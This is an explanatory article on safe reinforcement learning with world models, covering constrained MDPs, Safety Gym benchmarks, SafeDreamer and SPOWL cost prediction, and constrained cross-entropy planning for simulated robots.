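# Near-zero cost in safe reinforcement learning with world models

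## Rewards, costs and what near-zero cost means

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually a neural network that turns an observation into an action. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which the environment gives for unsafe events such as hitting an obstacle. The agent should collect as much reward as it can while keeping its cost low.

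Earning reward and avoiding cost usually conflict. An agent that ignores cost can drive straight through obstacles to its goal, while a careful agent has to go round them, and in most published comparisons the careful agent earns less reward, often far less. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) reported an exception. Its agent learns a predictive model of its environment, known as a world model, and uses it to foresee unsafe events. On two simulated robot tasks, it matched the reward of DreamerV3, a related agent that optimises reward alone, with almost no violations. Such results suggest that a system that predicts well might be both more capable and more careful. How strongly they support that idea depends on what the reward and cost figures measure, and on how low a cost must be for researchers to call it "near-zero".

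### The constrained problem

A designer could include safety in the reward by subtracting a fixed penalty for every collision. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post announcing a set of test environments, illustrates the problem with this approach using a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay enough, reckless driving is profitable and the agent will learn it. The alternative is to set an acceptable collision rate in advance and let training adjust the fine until the car meets that rate.

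Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can check before training which penalty will produce which level of safety. A penalty that is too small leads to unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large may prevent the agent from learning anything. They also argue that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, below which reducing cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer, and that a threshold is the natural way to express this. Work on near-zero cost in effect sets that point at about zero.

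The formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to another, a distribution of starting states, a reward r and a cost c for each step, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less, and a cost limit b. For a policy π, the expected reward and the expected cost are

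J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]  and  C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ],

where the sums run over time steps t and E is the average over the randomness in the environment and in the policy. The problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b.

In experiments, researchers usually score an agent by its total reward and total cost over one fixed-length episode, without discounting.

The constraint limits only the average total cost per episode. A policy that has no violations in nine episodes and collects a cost of 250 in the tenth satisfies a limit of 25. Ray and colleagues mention stricter constraints, which limit the probability of a high total, the average over the worst fraction of outcomes, or the expected cost in every state. Limiting the expected total remains the most widely adopted choice, according to *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark for safe agents.

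Many algorithms approach the problem with a Lagrange multiplier λ, the adjustable fine from OpenAI's example. The agent maximises J(π) − λ(C(π) − b). Training raises λ while the measured cost is above the limit b and lowers λ, though never below zero, when the cost is under the limit.

### Robots, tasks and hazards

Most agents with world models use the successor to Safety Gym, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). It rebuilt the original after the software linking it to its physics simulator, MuJoCo, stopped receiving updates, and it added robots, tasks and more realistic camera views. Five of its robots are relevant here. Point moves in a plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels, so even going straight takes coordination. Racecar steers like a real car, by angling its front wheels. Doggo and Ant each have four legs and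 must first learn to walk.

There are three main navigation tasks. In Goal, the robot drives to a marked spot, and a new spot appears elsewhere each time it arrives. In Push, it pushes a box to the spot. In Button, it must touch whichever of several buttons is lit. The agent earns a reward for completing each task and smaller rewards for getting closer.

Several kinds of hazard stand in the way, and they call for different kinds of care:

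- marked areas on the ground, which offer no physical resistance but cost the robot something whenever it is inside one
- vases, light objects that the robot must neither touch nor move
- pillars, which are large and fixed
- gremlins, which move around, so that the robot has to keep out of their path.

In the Button task, pressing a wrong button also counts as a violation. The digit in a task's name gives its difficulty: level 0 has no hazards, level 1 has some, and level 2 has many. PointGoal2, for example, is the Goal task with the Point robot and many hazards. The simulator changes the layout at the start of every episode so that an agent can't memorise a safe route. The agent receives either sensor readings, including lidar-like readings of nearby objects, or camera images alone.

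In Safety Gym's benchmark environments, the cost of a step is 1 if anything unsafe happened and 0 otherwise. An episode's total cost is therefore the number of its 1,000 steps that were unsafe, regardless of severity. For example, spending 30 steps crossing a marked area adds 30 to the total, while one hard collision with a gremlin may add only 1.

### Three measures

Ray and colleagues proposed that researchers report three figures for every agent, and Huang and colleagues adopted them.

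Episode return is the total reward over one episode, averaged over several episodes. Episode cost is the total cost over one episode, averaged in the same way. Both measure the agent at one point, usually the end of training. Huang and colleagues compute them from ten test episodes in which the agent no longer learns. Cost rate is the total cost during training divided by the number of training steps, so it includes every collision the agent had while learning. With a limit of 25 per episode and episodes of 1,000 steps, an agent whose episode cost averaged no more than the limit over training would have a cost rate of at most 0.025.

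Ray and colleagues defend the cost rate by arguing that a lower value means fewer unsafe events, but they concede that a run that swings wildly between safe and dangerous phases can have the same cost rate as a steady one. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that many benchmark studies omit the cost rate and compare only the return and cost of the final policy. This omission matters for any claim of near-zero cost, because such claims normally concern the finished agent. Huang and colleagues, for example, present SafeDreamer as the first algorithm to come close to zero cost "in final performance" from images alone on this benchmark.

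### The tradeoff in the first results

When Safety Gym appeared in 2019, Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms on its 18 environments with hazards. PPO and TRPO are standard methods that optimize only the reward. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a Lagrange multiplier on cost, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) recomputes its penalty at every update. The cost limit was 25. They trained each algorithm with three random seeds per environment, for 10 million steps with the Point and Car robots and 100 million with the Doggo robot.

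The table gives their results relative to unconstrained PPO, whose scores are 1 by definition. Violation here means the amount by which episode cost exceeds the limit, so an agent within its limit scores 0.

| Environments | PPO-Lagrangian, return | TRPO-Lagrangian, return | CPO, return | CPO, violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Level 1 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
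| Level 2 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Point | 0.35 | 0.57 | 1.01 | 0.35 |
| Car | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Doggo | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 1.07 |

Both Lagrangian methods roughly kept to the limit, with violations of about 0.02 to 0.03 across all 18 environments, but lost two thirds to three quarters of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward but exceeded the limit in almost every environment. Ray and colleagues concluded that costs and rewards "trade off against each other meaningfully". They tuned the algorithms by hand and warn that other settings might do better, but Tomilin and colleagues still say in their 2026 benchmark that high reward typically brings more cost.

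A tradeoff of this kind can have two sources, the task and the learner. Lowering the limit b can only remove policies from the permitted set, so the best achievable reward falls or stays the same, however good an algorithm's predictions are. The learner may also fail to find the best policy that the limit allows. The Doggo results point to the learner. Unconstrained PPO taught Doggo to walk and to collect high rewards, and the Lagrangian methods did well enough with Point on several tasks to show that the hazards were manageable. But constrained agents that had to control Doggo and avoid hazards at the same time made almost no progress. An agent in that position can gain reward without becoming less safe, so a better learner, with or without a world model, could improve both reward and safety.

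Nobody knows the best achievable reward on these tasks, so researchers use an unconstrained agent's reward as an estimate, which can be poor. In PointCircle2, one of the tasks Ji and colleagues report, the robot earns reward by running round a circle and incurs cost by crossing walls. CPO scored 85.2 with an episode cost of 21.2, inside the limit of 25, while unconstrained PPO scored 54.4. This was possible because PPO had not found the best behaviour either. A claim that a safe agent "matches" an unconstrained one therefore means little if the unconstrained agent performs poorly.

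### Why a limit near zero is harder

A limit of 25 lets the agent be in violation for 2.5% of its steps, and a limit of 2 reduces this to 0.2%. An average episode cost below 1 also limits how many episodes can contain any violation, because when every step costs 0 or 1, the proportion of such episodes cannot exceed the average episode cost (Markov's inequality). An average of 0.1 therefore guarantees that at least 90% of episodes have no violations, while an average of 25 gives no such guarantee. An average of exactly zero requires practically every episode to be free of violations, including those with an awkward layout or a gremlin that turns at the wrong moment.

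A low cost limit b also disturbs the Lagrange multiplier λ. Under the simplest update rule, λ changes after each episode in proportion to the measured cost minus b. At b = 25, a clean episode, with zero cost, lowers λ by 25 units, and a bad one, with a cost of 100, raises it by 75. At b = 2, the same bad episode raises λ by 98, and the agent needs 49 clean episodes to undo that. At b = 0, λ can never fall, because cost is never negative. It rises with every unsafe episode until the penalty is so large that staying put scores better than any attempt at the task. Practical versions of the rule are more refined, but Ji and colleagues describe a related effect in their baselines, where starting from a high multiplier makes exploration safer but can keep the agent from completing the task.

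Huang and colleagues report that, as the limit nears zero, existing Lagrangian methods often either exceed it or stay within it without completing the task. For agents without a world model, they attribute this to inaccurate critics, the networks that estimate future cost. This makes sense because an estimate that is off by two or three unsafe steps does little harm when the limit is 25 but makes a limit of 2 almost meaningless. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) describes another difficulty, which better estimates do not remove. The limit has to be loose enough during training for the agent to explore and tight enough to make the final policy safe, and near zero it is hard to find a value that does both.

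### What "near-zero" refers to

The field has no agreed threshold for near-zero cost. Huang and colleagues use the phrase for SafeDreamer's average episode cost after training. They report a 94.3% reduction compared with an earlier world-model agent, but this relative figure does not set an absolute level. Latyshev and colleagues use the phrase for a limit of 0.1, which applies to the discounted cost that their agent, SPOWL, expects from a given moment onward rather than to the total over an episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, which Ji and colleagues use for their baselines, one unsafe step in every thousand gives a discounted cost of 0.1. SPOWL's limit may therefore correspond to an episode cost of around 1. The limit is also a training target, which the trained agent can exceed.

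Tomilin and colleagues still follow the older convention, calling a policy safe when its episode cost is below 25. They conclude that learning safe policies from images "remains largely unsolved". This does not contradict SafeDreamer's near-zero costs from images, because none of the seven safe algorithms in their main comparison uses a world model.

Even a cost of exactly zero means little unless the reward is reported too. In Safety-Gymnasium the robot starts each episode in a safe place, and, as Huang and colleagues observe, it can satisfy the constraint by not moving. Ji and colleagues' results on DoggoGoal2 come close to this. Of the eight constrained algorithms they ran there, seven finished with an episode cost of 0.00, and none of the seven earned a reward above 0.1. Unconstrained PPO earned 42.0 at a cost of 123.3. The cost limit was 25, so the constrained agents could have taken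 some risk, but they had not learned to do the task. In a speed-limit task from the same benchmark, a running robot called HalfCheetah incurs cost whenever it goes too fast. PPO-Lagrangian also reached a cost of 0.00 there, but it earned a reward of 3,025, which is 43% of the 7,014 earned by unconstrained PPO. An agent with no world model can evidently reach zero cost and still do something useful, at least where the hazard is its own speed and not a set of obstacles that changes every episode.

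### Agents with and without a world model

PPO, TRPO, CPO and their relatives are model-free. They learn from experience which actions tend to bring reward and which tend to incur cost, without predicting the next state of the world. Ray and colleagues saw this as a basic limitation, because a model-free agent that keeps no store of past experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". They considered agents with a memory or a model the more interesting direction. A model-based agent learns a world model alongside its policy and can try out actions in that model, where a collision does no harm. It also tends to need less real experience. Huang and colleagues recorded SafeDreamer's results on image tasks after 2 million steps, while Ray and colleagues trained their Point and Car agents for 10 million, though the two studies differ in too many ways for the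 ratio to mean much.

A world model alone does not guarantee near-zero cost. Earlier safe agents with world models, including LAMBDA and Safe SLAC, did not reach it in several environments, and Huang and colleagues attribute this to errors in how those agents modelled their own safety. If a model misplaces a gremlin by half a metre, the agent can choose a path that ends in a collision. Danger is also hard to model accurately because, as Latyshev and colleagues note, an agent can learn an accurate model only by encountering some of the states it is supposed to avoid.

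## How a world model learns to predict danger

SafeDreamer extends DreamerV3's world model with an output that predicts cost. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented DreamerV3 as a general agent that learns more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to robot control, with the same settings. The cost output is easy to add but harder to make reliable, because the model keeps only a small part of each camera image and few of the steps it trains on are unsafe.

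### The parts of the model

The model compresses each observation into a latent state, a compact internal code, and predicts how that code changes from step to step rather than predicting the next image directly from the last one. Hafner and colleagues use a recurrent state-space model, whose latent state combines a recurrent part, hₜ, which carries information forward from earlier steps, with a discrete part, zₜ, which adds information from the current observation.

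| Part | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | h, z and the action from the previous step | hₜ |
| Encoder | hₜ and the current observation oₜ | zₜ |
| Predictor | hₜ alone | ẑₜ, a forecast of zₜ |
| Observation head, or decoder | hₜ and zₜ | a reconstruction of oₜ |
| Reward head | hₜ and zₜ | an estimate of the reward rₜ |
| Cost head | hₜ and zₜ | an estimate of the cost cₜ |

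The recurrent part matters for safety because a single image shows where a gremlin is but not which way it is moving. The discrete part limits how much information the model can keep from the current image. In SafeDreamer it has 48 variables with 48 possible values each, so it can hold at most 48 × log₂ 48 ≈ 268 bits. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, the size Huang and colleagues give for their racing tasks, contains 12,288 numbers. The discrete part therefore has to discard most of the image, and training determines whether it keeps the information about hazards.

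The encoder and the predictor both output probabilities, from which the model draws a sample, so the predictor can give probability to several possible futures. The predictor does not need an observation, so the model can imagine the future without the encoder. The model feeds each forecast ẑₜ back into the recurrent network with a proposed action and predicts a reward and a cost for every imagined state. SafeDreamer uses these predicted costs to compare actions before taking one.

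### The training loss

Huang and colleagues train all these parts together on stored experience, 64 sequences of 16 steps at a time. With the weights they report, the loss to be minimised is

The world model learns to predict danger by training a cost decoder alongside its observation and reward decoders. It minimizes the loss L = Σₜ [ 0.1 · KL(zₜ ‖ sg(ẑₜ)) + 0.5 · KL(sg(zₜ) ‖ ẑₜ) − ln O(oₜ) − ln R(rₜ) − ln C(cₜ) ], where zₜ is the latent state inferred from the current observation, ẑₜ is the model's prediction of that state, and sg stops gradients. The first KL term makes the inferred state easier to predict, and the second trains the prediction to match it. The last three terms train the decoders O, R and C to assign high probability to the actual observation oₜ, reward rₜ and cost cₜ, where cost is the signal that marks unsafe behavior.

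KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. The stop-gradient operator, sg, treats whatever is inside it as a constant, so each KL term adjusts only one of the two distributions. O, R and C are the probabilities the three heads assign to the observation, reward and cost that actually occurred.

The KL term with weight 0.5 trains the predictor by moving its forecast, made before the observation arrives, towards the code that the encoder produces afterwards. This teaches the model the consequences of actions.

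The KL term with weight 0.1 pushes the encoder towards codes that the predictor can forecast. Some of this pressure is useful, because imagined futures soon go wrong if the code is full of unpredictable detail. Too much makes the encoder drop whatever is hard to forecast, including a hazard that comes into view for the first time. Hafner and colleagues describe the same dilemma for other tasks. Complex 3D scenes need strong pressure to remove irrelevant detail, while games in which single pixels matter need weak pressure. They resolve it by using a small weight and by ignoring either KL term once it falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). DreamerV3 also gives the encoder term a weight of 0.1, but it gives the term that trains the predictor a weight of 1, twice as much as SafeDreamer does.

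With only the two KL terms, training could produce a useless encoder. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that an encoder with a constant output allows perfect prediction but gives the agent no information. The three remaining terms prevent this by requiring the latent state to contain information about the world.

The observation term, −ln O, is small when the decoder can rebuild the image from the latent state. It applies to every pixel at every step, whether or not anything rewarding or dangerous is happening. *MuDreamer* (2024), which proposes a version of Dreamer without this term, says that in the original the term forces all information about the observation to pass through the model's hidden state. The reward term, −ln R, favours information that helps predict reward, such as the distance to the goal.

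Adding the cost term, −ln C, makes this a safety model. If cost is either 0 or 1, the term penalises confident mistakes heavily. When the cost head gives a step a 1% probability of being unsafe, the loss is ln 100 ≈ 4.6 if the step turns out to be unsafe and only 0.01 if it is safe. In Huang and colleagues' settings, the observation, reward and cost terms all have weight 1, but their influence is far from equal because the observation term covers thousands of pixel values and the other two cover a single number each.

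### Why unsafe steps are hard to learn

Unsafe steps are rare even while an agent is learning. Latyshev and colleagues trained SafeDreamer on seven tasks with sensor readings as input, and between 0.7% and 2.6% of its training steps were unsafe. Examples of danger become scarcer as the policy improves, because a safer agent adds few new ones to its stored experience.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 training steps are unsafe, and that the cost head begins by giving every step a 50% chance of being unsafe. Its total loss is 1,000 × ln 2 ≈ 693. The head can reduce this without learning anything about hazards. If it gives every step the same probability p, the loss is

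−10 ln p − 990 ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.01, where it comes to about 56. Learning only that danger is rare has removed 92% of the loss. If we count a prediction as "unsafe" when it exceeds 50%, this head is right on 99% of steps and misses every collision. The remaining 56 units do give it a reason to tell dangerous states from safe ones, so an unweighted cost head can improve further. But the incentive is weak, and it comes from ten steps that may all belong to one or two incidents.

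A cost head that predicts 0.01 at every step also overestimates danger in safe places. Over a 1,000-step episode, its predictions add up to a cost of 10, five times a limit of 2, even if the robot stands still in the open. On image tasks, Huang and colleagues set the limit to 2 rather than zero because their models estimate a small positive cost even in completely safe states, so every plan might exceed a limit of zero.

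Latyshev and colleagues report that SPOWL's early cost predictions were too optimistic, which they blame on safe transitions heavily outnumbering unsafe ones in the data. On PointGoal1, where the dynamics are simple, a version of SPOWL that chose actions using only its world model quickly learned to collect reward but had a higher cost rate than the full agent. They attribute this to the same imbalance, which made the cost components learn more slowly than the rest. A world model can therefore still be poor at predicting danger after it has learned to predict movement and reward well.

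### Weights, two-hot targets and symlog

The most direct remedy is to give unsafe steps more weight in the cost loss. In the example, a weight of 99 makes the ten unsafe steps count as much as the 990 safe ones. The best constant prediction is then 0.5, which was the head's initial prediction, so the head can reduce its loss only by distinguishing unsafe steps from safe ones.

Huang and colleagues tried several weights with the version of SafeDreamer that trains a cautious policy on imagined experience, running it for 1 million steps on PointGoal1 and 2 million on PointGoal2. The weight affected how cost fell during training, and they conclude that a higher weight "might aid" the reduction. They suspect that the weights work by offsetting the imbalance, and recommend tuning them to how often costs occur in a given environment.

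The weight needs tuning because it distorts the predictions. Consider 100 moments near the edge of a marked area that the model cannot distinguish, 20 of which turn out to be unsafe. An unweighted head would learn to predict 0.20, the correct probability. With a weight of 99 on the unsafe moments, it would learn to predict 99 × 20 / (99 × 20 + 80) ≈ 0.96. The agent would then treat a place that is usually safe as almost certain to be dangerous, and might give up reward to avoid it. Some of the extra safety from a heavier weight may therefore come from exaggerated warnings rather than more accurate ones.

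The other two remedies concern the size of the numbers to be predicted, and Huang and colleagues describe them for the critics. The future cost that SafeDreamer's cost critic has to estimate is zero in many states and can be large in a few, so an ordinary squared-error loss would let the few large values dominate. The symlog function compresses them:

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1).

It turns a cost of 1 into 0.69 and a cost of 100 into 4.6, and it leaves values near zero almost unchanged.

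With a two-hot target, the network then predicts probabilities over a set of bins instead of a single number. If the bins sit at whole numbers on the symlog scale, a future cost of 3 becomes ln 4 ≈ 1.39, which lies between bins 1 and 2. The target gives bin 1 a probability of 0.61 and bin 2 a probability of 0.39, and the network learns to match these probabilities. Hafner and colleagues favor this method because the size of a training update no longer depends on the size of the number. The network can also predict that a state will probably lead to no cost but might lead to a very large one.

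The way the critic turns its probabilities back into one number matters for safety. Suppose a state has a 90% chance of no future cost and a 10% chance of a cost of 40, for an average of 4. In the SafeDreamer formula given by Huang and colleagues, the critic first averages on the symlog scale, getting 0.1 × ln 41 ≈ 0.37, and then converts the result back to about 0.45. Hafner and colleagues' formula converts the bins before averaging and gives the correct 4. SafeDreamer's formula therefore gives much too low an estimate for an unlikely but serious danger.

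Symlog and two-hot targets do little to correct the imbalance between safe and unsafe steps. When the cost of a single step is always 0 or 1, there are no large values to compress, and transforming the targets doesn't make unsafe steps any less rare.

### Removing reconstruction from SafeDreamer

In an ablation experiment on PointGoal1, Huang and colleagues removed the observation term, which trains the decoder, from SafeDreamer's loss and trained the agent again. Its reward rose more slowly, and its cost did not fall. They infer that the cost head's accuracy is linked to how well the model reconstructs camera images.

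Reconstructing observations plausibly helps the model predict cost in this task. The hazards are marked areas that the robot can drive through freely, so they affect neither its movement nor its reward. Without the observation term, only the cost term would train the encoder to represent them, and it has few examples to train on. Reconstruction requires the encoder to represent the hazards whenever they are visible, including at the many steps when the robot is far from them. The cost head then only has to learn how that representation relates to cost.

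On tasks without a cost signal, DreamerV3 shows a similar dependence. In tests on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues kept either the reconstruction loss or the reward and value predictions from shaping the latent state. Performance depended mainly on reconstruction, whereas they say earlier algorithms relied on reward and value signals.

Huang and colleagues also varied the size of zₜ, the discrete part of the latent state, on the more crowded PointGoal2. Cost dropped more when zₜ was larger. They took this as a sign that perception limits the cost model, especially in complex visual scenes. A crowded scene needs more bits to describe, but a larger latent state may also make the whole agent more capable. Hafner and colleagues found that larger versions of DreamerV3 scored higher and needed less experience on tasks unrelated to safety.

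Each experiment used one task and judged the model by the behaviour of the finished agent. Cost was lower with changes that should improve the model's representation of the scene. Huang and colleagues reasonably interpret this to mean that the cost predictions themselves became more accurate, though the experiments did not test this directly.

### A world model without a decoder

SPOWL achieves low costs with a world model that never reconstructs its observations. The model comes from TD-MPC2, a continuous-control agent that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks among the strongest of its kind. In *TD-MPC2*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) argue that predicting raw observations far ahead is difficult and does not necessarily lead to good control, though they acknowledge that reconstruction offers a rich learning signal. Their model predicts only what a decision depends on, namely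 the next latent state, the reward and the total reward to come. *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025), which builds on TD-MPC2, adds that reconstruction takes a lot of computation and that much of an observation is irrelevant to control.

For safety this approach carries an obvious risk, because a hazard can be irrelevant to reward. Latyshev and colleagues deal with it by adding two kinds of cost prediction. SPOWL's loss at each step has five terms:

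- a consistency term, the squared difference between the predicted next latent state and the one the encoder computes from the real next observation
- a reward term
- a reward-value term, for the discounted reward still to come
- a cost term, averaged over several cost networks
- a cost-value term, for the discounted cost still to come, also averaged over several networks.

The consistency term serves the same purpose as SafeDreamer's stronger KL term and carries the same risk that the code becomes constant and useless. SPOWL has no decoder, so its reward, cost and value terms have to prevent this. SPOWL also inherits a normalisation step that divides the latent state into groups of non-negative numbers, with each group adding up to 1. Hansen and colleagues found this step essential for stable training.

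The cost-value term helps with the shortage of unsafe steps. A collision produces a cost of 1 at a single step, but it also raises the expected future cost at the steps before it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 ten steps before a collision and about 0.61 fifty steps before. One collision therefore provides a warning signal for dozens of earlier states, and in SPOWL this signal shapes the latent state directly. SafeDreamer also has a cost critic, but its world-model loss contains no value term, so without reconstruction the only safety information in that loss would be the cost of individual steps.

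Latyshev and colleagues tested whether SPOWL would benefit from a decoder. They added one purely as an extra training signal, with loss weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. In another version, they replaced the consistency term with the decoder and gave it that term's usual weight of 20. The decoder did not improve safety and significantly lowered reward. They suggest that it interferes with learning the value estimates.

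### Why the two results differ

SPOWL works only with vector observations (sensor readings), which already contain the distances to hazards, so its encoder doesn't have to learn what a hazard looks like. SafeDreamer's ablations used camera images, in which a hazard is a patch of coloured pixels whose size and position change as the agent moves. A few dozen unsafe steps may be enough to learn that a short lidar distance is dangerous, but far too few to learn to recognise a vase from every angle.

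An image-based test of TD-MPC2 complicates this explanation. Hansen and colleagues gave the model a small image encoder and found that it performed about as well as DreamerV3 on ten control tasks, without a decoder or retuning. Images alone evidently don't make reconstruction necessary. However, these tasks had no costs, so the result doesn't show that a model without a decoder would learn to detect hazards that the agent rarely touches and that don't affect reward. Latyshev and colleagues leave extending SPOWL to images for future work.

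SafeDreamer also relies on its decoder for vector observations, and does so more directly. On those tasks, it doesn't use the cost head. It computes the cost from the reconstructed observation, presumably by checking the predicted distances to hazards, which allows the cost limit to be set to zero. This method avoids class imbalance because nothing has to learn from rare unsafe steps. It works only where a designer can write a rule that turns an observation into a cost, which is much harder for an image.

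The experiments also made opposite changes. Huang and colleagues removed the main learning signal from a model built around it and, as far as they describe the test, did not replace it, while Latyshev and colleagues added a signal to a model that already had a working alternative. Both changes made a tuned system worse, which often happens when researchers change one part and leave the rest as it was. The fairest comparison is the version of SPOWL in which the decoder replaced the consistency term, but it still kept the value terms that SafeDreamer's world model lacks.

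SafeDreamer and TD-MPC2 also differ in the form of their latent states, though this difference is probably smaller. SafeDreamer's zₜ is discrete and random, while TD-MPC2's latent state is continuous and determined by the input. In *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (2025), giving TD-MPC2 a discrete, random latent state improved performance somewhat on ten tasks from one benchmark and left it about the same on ten from another. None of these tasks measured safety.

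### Which predictions matter for safety

SafeDreamer's results suggest that an agent is safer when its world model represents more of the scene. SPOWL's results suggest that an agent can reach low costs with a model that cannot reconstruct the scene, and that training the model to reconstruct it does not help. These findings are compatible if safety depends on predicting cost and reconstruction is one way to learn to do that. Reconstruction helps most where hazards are visible but hard to recognise, and where unsafe steps are too rare to train the encoder to pick out the relevant features. Where the sensors already detect hazards, reconstruction mainly competes with more useful training signals.

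Zhu calls a latent state "control sufficient" if an agent that uses it can do as well as one with access to the full history of observations. For a safe agent, the state must include everything needed to stay within the cost limit. Huang and colleagues show videos in which their model, after 25 frames of context, predicts the next 45 from the actions alone, including a Racecar gradually steering away from a vase. A detailed reconstruction does not guarantee that the latent state is control sufficient, because an image can be almost perfect overall and still misplace the vase by a few pixels. That error hardly affects the observation loss but can determine whether the cost is 0 or 1.

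The claim that better prediction makes agents safer is therefore too broad. A model's average error over all pixels or all steps can fall while it predicts the rare unsafe steps as badly as before. A direct test would measure how often the cost predictions miss an unsafe step or raise a false alarm, and compare this with the cost the agent then incurs. The reconstruction experiments on SafeDreamer and SPOWL compare only the agents' reward and cost, so they cannot distinguish an agent that predicts danger more accurately from one that is only more cautious.

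## Planning a safe action inside the model

One way for an agent to act on its cost predictions is to plan online. Before each action, the agent simulates many possible action sequences in its world model, discards those that look dangerous and takes the first action of the best remaining sequence. Huang and colleagues built a version of SafeDreamer that uses this method, which they call online safety-reward planning (OSRP). Its search procedure is older than SafeDreamer and originally used no world model.

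### The constrained cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method finds good solutions by repeated sampling. It draws candidates at random from a probability distribution, scores them, and refits the distribution to a small group of the best, known as the elites. The next candidates resemble the ones that did well. The method needs only the scores, so it works even when the link between a candidate and its score is too complicated to analyse.

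Wen and Topcu (2018), in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to problems with a safety limit. Their candidates are policies, each a complete set of weights for a small neural network. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a number of policies from the current distribution.
2. Run each policy to estimate its average reward and average cost.
3. Check whether a set fraction of the policies, or more, keep their cost within the limit. If so, the elites are the policies within the limit that earn the most reward. If not, the elites are the policies with the lowest cost, whatever they earn.
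4. Refit the distribution to the elites.

The method therefore ignores reward when choosing the elites until enough candidates are safe. Wen and Topcu justify this order by arguing that a policy with somewhat less than the best possible reward is usually acceptable, whereas breaking a safety constraint even slightly can have serious consequences. The method needs no penalty weight, and it can start from policies that all break the limit.

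Wen and Topcu tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach one region and avoid another, with four combinations of objective and constraint. Starting from an unsafe policy, the method found policies within the limit in all four. CPO, the constrained algorithm that often exceeded its limit in Safety Gym, needed far more samples or settled on a policy outside the limit. They also proved that the search converges under certain conditions, including that the number of samples grows each round, though possibly only to a local optimum.

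The drawback is that the method has to run every candidate policy, and it doesn't use the results to predict how untried policies will perform. This would cause many collisions on a real robot, but in a world model a bad candidate only wastes computing time.

### From policies to action sequences

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, moved the search into a learned model, where each candidate is now a short sequence of actions that starts from the robot's current state. The agent executes only the first action of the chosen sequence, observes the result and plans again, a scheme known as model predictive control. Replanning from a fresh observation each time keeps prediction errors from building up.

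The planner draws 500 sequences of eight actions, keeps at most 12 elites and runs for about eight rounds. Four or five separately trained networks predict where each sequence leads, and the planner counts a step as unsafe if any of the networks predicts an unsafe state. A sequence is acceptable only if none of its steps is unsafe.

A simpler planner subtracts a large penalty from a sequence's reward for every unsafe step and then runs an ordinary search. Liu and colleagues compared their planner with two such planners that used the same learned models. One ran the ordinary cross-entropy method, and the other picked the best of 5,000 random sequences. The table shows the number of violations in the first 10,000 training steps.

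| Task | Unsafe sequences discarded | Penalty, cross-entropy search | Penalty, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| PointGoal2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| CarGoal1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| CarGoal2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

Discarding unsafe sequences reduced violations by roughly 60% to 95%, with slightly less reward. Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage over the penalised cross-entropy search to what happens close to a hazard, where few candidates are safe. Suppose only four of the 500 sequences are safe and steer left, while the rest steer right into a marked area. The penalised search ranks the four safe sequences at the top and fills the other eight elite places with unsafe ones. A larger penalty makes no difference because it leaves the order unchanged. The search then refits its distribution to the average of all 12, so the distribution leans right and the next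 round contains even more unsafe candidates. Liu and colleagues' planner refits to the four safe sequences alone, so it moves left.

### SafeDreamer's planner, step by step

OSRP also searches over action sequences, but it imagines them in the latent space of SafeDreamer's world model and chooses its elites much as Wen and Topcu do. For every decision it goes through these steps:

1. The encoder turns the current observation into a latent state.
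2. The planner draws 500 sequences of 15 actions from a normal distribution with its own mean and spread for each step. On tasks with sensor readings, a policy trained only for reward contributes another 25 sequences. On image tasks it contributes none.
3. The world model imagines the outcome of each sequence and predicts a reward and a cost at every step.
4. Each sequence receives a reward score, which combines the predicted rewards with a critic's estimate of the reward still to come, and a cost score, which covers only the 15 imagined steps.
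5. The planner scales the cost score up to a whole episode and accepts the sequence as safe if the result is below the cost limit.
6. If enough sequences are safe, the safe ones with the highest reward scores become the elites. If too few are safe, the planner takes the sequences with the lowest cost scores from the full set.
7. The planner refits the means and spreads to the elites and goes back to step 2, for six rounds in all.
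8. It then draws one sequence from the final distribution and executes the first action, which the robot repeats for four simulator steps.

Each decision takes 6 × 500 × 15 = 45,000 imagined steps. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this is slow, and for applications that must react in real time they offer a version of SafeDreamer that trains a cautious policy in advance. The search also gets harder as the robot gets more complex. The Point robot has two controls, so a 15-step plan consists of 30 numbers, and a four-legged robot needs many more. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which proposes using gradients through the model to improve plans, describes planning by sampling as highly inefficient or even intractable in high-dimensional spaces.

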